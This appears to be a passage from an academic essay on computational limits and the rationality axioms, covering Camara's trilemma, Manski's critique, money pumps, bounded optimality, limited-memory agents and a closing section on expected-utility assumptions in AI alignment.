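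The result also depends on how the utility function is written. If it is a table with a value for every affordable bundle, the consumer can find the best bundle by reading through the table. Gilboa and colleagues use a formula instead, because they doubt that people imagine every possible bundle.

Gilboa and colleagues expect consumers to respond to the difficulty of finding the best bundle by copying each other and by dividing their income into separate budgets. Copying works because it is easy to check whether someone else's bundle is better, even if it is hard to find that bundle oneself. But they don't measure how much of the best payoff consumers get from either habit, or compare it with what a consumer short of time could get while obeying the axioms. Their result therefore shows that the consumer's problem is hard, but doesn't establish a rationality gap.

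## Whether the axioms remain a standard of rationality

Camara takes the trilemma as a reason to redefine rationality, and in the 2020 draft calls for definitions that allow for approximate optimisation. Camara also suggests in that draft that sophisticated agents may be especially likely to look irrational, because narrow bracketing, a naive habit, satisfies the axioms.

A definition of rationality for agents short of time is hard to write. Suppose we call a rule rational if it is fast and guarantees at least half of the best available utility. An investor whose utility is the square root of her income could then choose a sure 0.3 over a sure 1, since √0.3 is about 0.55, which is more than half of √1. This definition is clearly too lenient, because she has time to see that 1 is better.

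Suppose instead that we call a fast rule rational if no other fast rule weakly dominates it. If P ≠ NP and the objective is NP-hard to maximise, then no fast rule passes this test, because every fast rule makes a mistake on at least one menu. A second program can store the best lottery for that menu and follow the original rule everywhere else. This program is still fast, never does worse than the original, and does better on that menu. But it also makes mistakes, so a third program dominates it in the same way, and so on.

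The greedy rule therefore fails this test as well. Every fast rule is weakly dominated by some other fast rule, so being weakly dominated isn't enough to make an axiom-abiding rule irrational. The case against such a rule rests on the size of the improvement, and on the fact that one short program, written before the agent sees any menu, guarantees half of the best payoff on every menu.

### Whether consistency between menus matters

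Manski, in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008; journal version *Actualist rationality*, 2011), criticises the axioms on grounds that don't involve computing time. An agent's payoff comes from the menu it actually faces, but the axioms relate its choice from that menu to choices from menus it may never see. Manski proposes a principle he calls respect for actuality, which is that advice to an agent should promote its welfare in the problem it actually has.

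Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes an agent that already knows what it would choose from every menu. Manski objects that such an agent doesn't need advice, and that an agent that does need it learns from the theorem only how to describe a decision it hasn't yet made. The case for the axioms then depends on whether people find them compelling. Savage wrote that noticing a cycle in his own preferences made him uncomfortable, much as contradictory beliefs did, and that he found it easy to reverse one of the preferences. He admitted that he could not say much about why consistency is desirable.

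One of Manski's examples is a farmer with three fields. In a good year for corn, each field of corn earns 2 and each field of soy loses 1. In a good year for soy, the figures are reversed. A fallow field earns nothing. The farmer must choose between corn and soy in the first field, soy and fallow in the second, and corn and fallow in the third. If he plants corn in the first and soy in the second and leaves the third fallow, he earns 1 in either kind of year. He earns the same if he plants soy in the first and corn in the third and leaves the second fallow. Every other plan earns nothing or makes a loss in one kind of year.

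If we look at one field at a time, the farmer seems to prefer corn to soy, soy to fallow and fallow to corn. This apparent cycle is reasonable because it diversifies his crops. The three fields form a product menu, and his choice is consistent with the axioms if we apply them to complete plans. For example, if the two kinds of year are equally likely, his plan has the highest expected square root of total profit among the plans that never make a loss. So the example shows that we shouldn't demand transitivity between parts of a plan, but not that an agent gains by violating it between whole plans.

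Manski replaces the axioms with two requirements. The agent should not choose a weakly dominated option, which is one where another option does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. If the agent uses probabilities, it should also avoid stochastically dominated options. An option is stochastically dominated if another is at least as likely to exceed every given level of welfare and more likely to exceed some level. Manski considers any choice that meets these requirements rational and gives expected utility no special status.

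When we apply these requirements to the rules in Camara's argument, we find that the greedy rule can pick a weakly dominated combination. Suppose an investor's first asset pays either a sure 0.5 or 1 if a coin lands heads, and her second pays either a sure 0.49 or 1 if the same coin lands tails. The greedy rule takes the sure 0.5, because √0.5 is more than 0.5. It then takes the sure 0.49, which brings the payoff to 0.995, compared with 0.966 for the risky option. Her total is 0.99, but if she had taken both risky options, she would have received 1 whichever way the coin fell.

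An investor who picks the lottery with the highest average from each list never chooses a dominated combination, since the combination that dominates it would have a higher average total. She therefore meets Manski's requirements on the menu with d + 2 slices, even though she picks every bad lottery there and gets 19.8 per cent of the best payoff for d = 100.

For the fruit shopper, no fast rule can always meet the requirements. Manski points out that when welfare takes only two values, avoiding stochastic dominance means maximising the probability of the better one. On the menus that encode MAX 2-SAT, this is the same as maximising the number of clauses that hold, which is NP-hard. Avoiding weak dominance is also hard if the clauses have three parts. An assignment that satisfies every clause gives the shopper fruit in every slice, so it dominates any assignment that fails a clause. A rule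 that always avoided dominated combinations would therefore solve 3-SAT. Manski's agent lacks knowledge of the world but has all the time it needs to compare its options.

Camara acknowledges Manski's influence but points out that the gap gives a positive reason to violate the axioms and measures how much an agent loses by obeying them. The two halves of Camara's result also differ in relevance under respect for actuality. The greedy guarantee matters to every agent with a suitable objective because it holds on whichever menu the agent faces. The low guarantee of axiom-abiding rules comes from their worst menus, which a particular agent may never face.

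### Money pumps

Defenders of the axioms reply that inconsistency costs money. In the economist Ken Binmore's version of this argument, which Manski quotes, Pandora prefers an orange to an apple, a fig to an orange and an apple to a fig. A trader gives her an apple, then swaps it for an orange, the orange for a fig and the fig for an apple, charging a penny per swap. She ends up with the apple she started with and three pence less. The trader can repeat this until she has no money left.

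Manski answers that Pandora loses because she neither remembers earlier trades nor expects later ones. If she knew that all three offers were coming, she would treat them as one decision and refuse to pay for trades that leave her with what she started with.

A similar trick works on an investor who follows the greedy rule. Suppose she has the two assets from the earlier example. The first offers either 1 on heads or a sure 0.2, and the second either 1 on heads or a sure 0.1. She also has 0.01 in cash, which counts towards her total.

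1. The greedy rule picks both risky options. With her cash, they are worth 0.759.
2. For a fee of 0.001, a trader offers to replace the first risky option with the sure 0.2. She compares the two portfolios, finds that the new one is worth 0.778 and accepts.
3. The trader lets her choose again from the original lists, free of charge. She runs the greedy rule again and returns to both risky options.

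After ten rounds she has lost all her cash and holds the lotteries she began with, now worth 0.707. Keeping the better of two answers doesn't help here, because her old rule picks both sure incomes, which are worth only 0.557 even before fees.

She can protect herself without obeying the axioms. If she counts the portfolio she already holds as a candidate whenever she chooses again, and keeps the best candidate, no trade or new choice can lower her expected payoff. She never completes a full round of trades, because it would leave her with the same lotteries and less cash. This precaution takes one extra evaluation each time, and she keeps the guarantee of half. It also protects an agent that chooses at random.

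Obeying the axioms would also stop the pump, but it can expose her to much larger losses. Suppose she maximises the sum of the square roots, like the investor with two accounts in the first section, but has a hundred accounts. If she has 1 in one account, she will trade it for 0.00011 in each of the hundred accounts, because the sum of the square roots rises from 1 to about 1.05. This single trade reduces her total income to 0.011 and her payoff, measured by her true objective, by almost 90 per cent.

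Money-pump arguments can target the other axioms too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes Johan Gustafsson's version as the most extensive. He first uses a money pump to defend completeness, then relies on completeness to argue for transitivity, independence and continuity. Elliott Thornley replied that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the pump by refusing any offer that is worse than one it has already turned down, and Sami Petersen formalised this rule. Like the investor's precaution, it requires the agent to consider its past choices. Money pumps are therefore a good argument against choosing as if each offer were the first, but a weak one for maximising a single utility function on every menu.

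### Choosing a program instead of a lottery

Another response keeps the axioms but applies them to the agent's choice of program. The agent should pick the program with the highest expected utility, taking into account the resources used to run it, even if the program's choices from menus violate the axioms. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II rationality". A related standard is bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in 1995. It requires an agent's program to do at least as well in its environment as any other program that the agent's machine could run.

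In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) use a game about prime numbers to model the choice of program. The player sees a random odd number and can either say whether it is prime or play safe and take $1. A correct answer earns $2 and a wrong one costs $1,000. If thinking took no time or effort, the player should work out the answer however long the number was. In practice, most people would play safe once the number got long enough.

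In one version, the number has about a hundred binary digits. Any program that runs for at least two units of time reduces its user's payoff by 2, while printing a fixed answer carries no penalty. About 3 per cent of odd numbers of this size are prime, so we can compare three programs.

| Program | Expected utility |
|---|---:|
| Test whether the number is prime | 0 |
| Always answer "not prime" | about −27 |
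| Always play safe | 1 |

Playing safe is best even though testing for primes takes only polynomial time. This model can therefore handle a fixed number of decisions and a fixed time budget, both of which Camara's definition of tractability leaves out.

It also leads to a more moderate verdict on the rationality gap. The investor who meets the menu with 102 slices only 1 per cent of the time would gain about 0.008 on average by also running the greedy rule and keeping the better answer. She should switch if the extra computation reduces her expected utility by less than that, and otherwise keep her axiom-abiding rule. In both cases she chooses whichever of the two programs has the higher expected utility.

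If the player picks a program after seeing the number, the best one immediately prints the right answer, but the player doesn't know which program that is. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, deal with this by letting the agent assign probabilities to mathematically impossible states, such as one in which a composite number is prime. The agent can then be unsure of a fact that it could in principle compute. Applying the axioms to the choice of program thus means giving up the usual assumption that a rational agent is certain of every mathematical truth.

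The approach can explain some apparently irrational habits. When Harvard offered its staff new health plans, older professors who already had a plan chose the new plans less often than new professors did. Someone who is content with her plan may reasonably decide that studying the alternatives isn't worth the effort. But the model can explain too much, because Halpern and Pass concede that we can make any computable strategy optimal by assuming a large enough penalty for computing every other strategy. Unless we measure these penalties independently, the axioms rule out very little when applied to programs.

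### The regress problem

Choosing the best program is itself a computation. Suppose the agent knows it will face one particular menu. The best program for that menu prints the best lottery without further computation. An agent that could always find the best program quickly could therefore always find the best lottery quickly, so choosing among programs does not avoid the original problem.

Halpern and Pass assume that players know which machine is best, from experience or theoretical analysis, so their model doesn't deduct any utility for working it out. We could deduct utility for the time spent searching for a program, but the agent would then have to decide how long to search, and that decision takes time too. Savage suspected that accounting for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox, and his suspicion seems at least partly justified.

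Bounded optimality stops the regress by evaluating the agent's program from outside. The agent doesn't have to choose its own program, because evolution, training or a designer may have supplied it. This works well as a standard for judging or designing agents, but it doesn't help an agent decide what to do next.

A proven guarantee is a more modest solution. The investor can adopt the greedy rule without comparing all programs, because the proof that it earns at least half covers every menu in advance. She can still look for a better program and stop at any point without losing the guarantee. But she can no longer claim that the program she chose is the best, only that it is good enough.

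### Limited memory and limited samples

A shortage of memory, like a shortage of time, can make violations worthwhile. The economist Andrea Wilson studied an agent with limited memory that has to judge whether the world is in a good or a bad state, as a juror judges whether a defendant is innocent or guilty. The agent receives a long series of signals and doesn't know in advance when it will have to decide. With unlimited memory, it would count the signals of each type.

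Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe Wilson's solution for an agent with only N memory states. The best such agent arranges its memory states in a line from "good" to "bad" and moves along it only when it receives the strongest signal for "good" or the strongest signal for "bad". Once it reaches either end, it is very unlikely to move back.

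The order of the evidence therefore matters. Suppose two agents see the same signals. Each has five memory states, numbered 0 (good) to 4 (bad), and they start in states 1 and 2. The first signals favour "good", and each agent moves down one state. Later signals favour "bad". The agent in state 0 stays there and decides for "good", while the other climbs to state 4 and decides for "bad". (The printed example reverses the two decisions by mistake.) The agents violate the rule for updating probabilities, under which the order of such signals should make no difference. The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern don't cover updating.

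Halpern and colleagues also consider a world that occasionally changes. In each round, the agent can play safe and earn 0, or take a risk that earns 1 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one. It receives one of four signals, but only if it takes the risk. In one experiment, the state changed with probability 0.001 per round. A simple program with five memory states, which ignored the two weaker signals, earned more than 0.4 per round on average. An agent that always knew the state would earn 0.5, and one that chose at random would earn 0. So an agent can ignore relevant evidence and lose surprisingly little.

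An agent can also save time by estimating expected utility from a few samples. Suppose lottery A pays 1 or 3 and lottery B pays 0 or 2, each with equal probability. A stochastically dominates B, so an expected utility maximiser who prefers more money would never pick B. But an agent that doesn't know the odds, and imagines one random outcome of each, will see 1 for A and 2 for B a quarter of the time and pick B. With two samples of each and ties broken at random, the error rate falls to about 19 per cent. Since A is worth 1 more than B on average, the second samples are worth about 0.06 together. If the time needed to draw them is worth more than that, the agent should stop after one sample of each and accept more violations of dominance.

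Limited time can also make it sensible to respond to a decoy, an option that nobody would choose but that changes the choice between two others. Suppose the values of options A and B are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent has no time to estimate either. Both have an expected value of 1/2, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. Now suppose there is also an option D, with a value drawn in the same way, and the agent sees immediately that A is better than D. The expected value of A rises to 2/3, because A is the better of two random draws, while that of B is still 1/2. The agent should now pick A. No fixed ranking of A and B explains this change, because the presence of D gives the agent information about A that it had no time to compute.

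### Camara's theorem in AI alignment

Many AI alignment researchers have assumed that advanced systems will maximise expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Camara's theorem against this assumption. They argue that even if the axioms were requirements of rationality, a system with limited computing power might have to choose between obeying them and coming close to its original goal. The theorem supports this for systems that face many related decisions and have objectives that produce a gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that most utility functions are intractable to maximise, but intractability alone doesn't show that obeying the axioms makes a system do much worse. A slightly curved objective can be NP-hard and still have a gap of only 1.01. They acknowledge that their argument would fail if P = NP, or if AI systems had enough resources to solve all the relevant problems in practice.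 The second exception is important because the theorem doesn't restrict what a system can do with any fixed number of decisions. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a system that violates the axioms to be harmless, since such a system can still pursue its goal effectively, as one using the greedy rule does.
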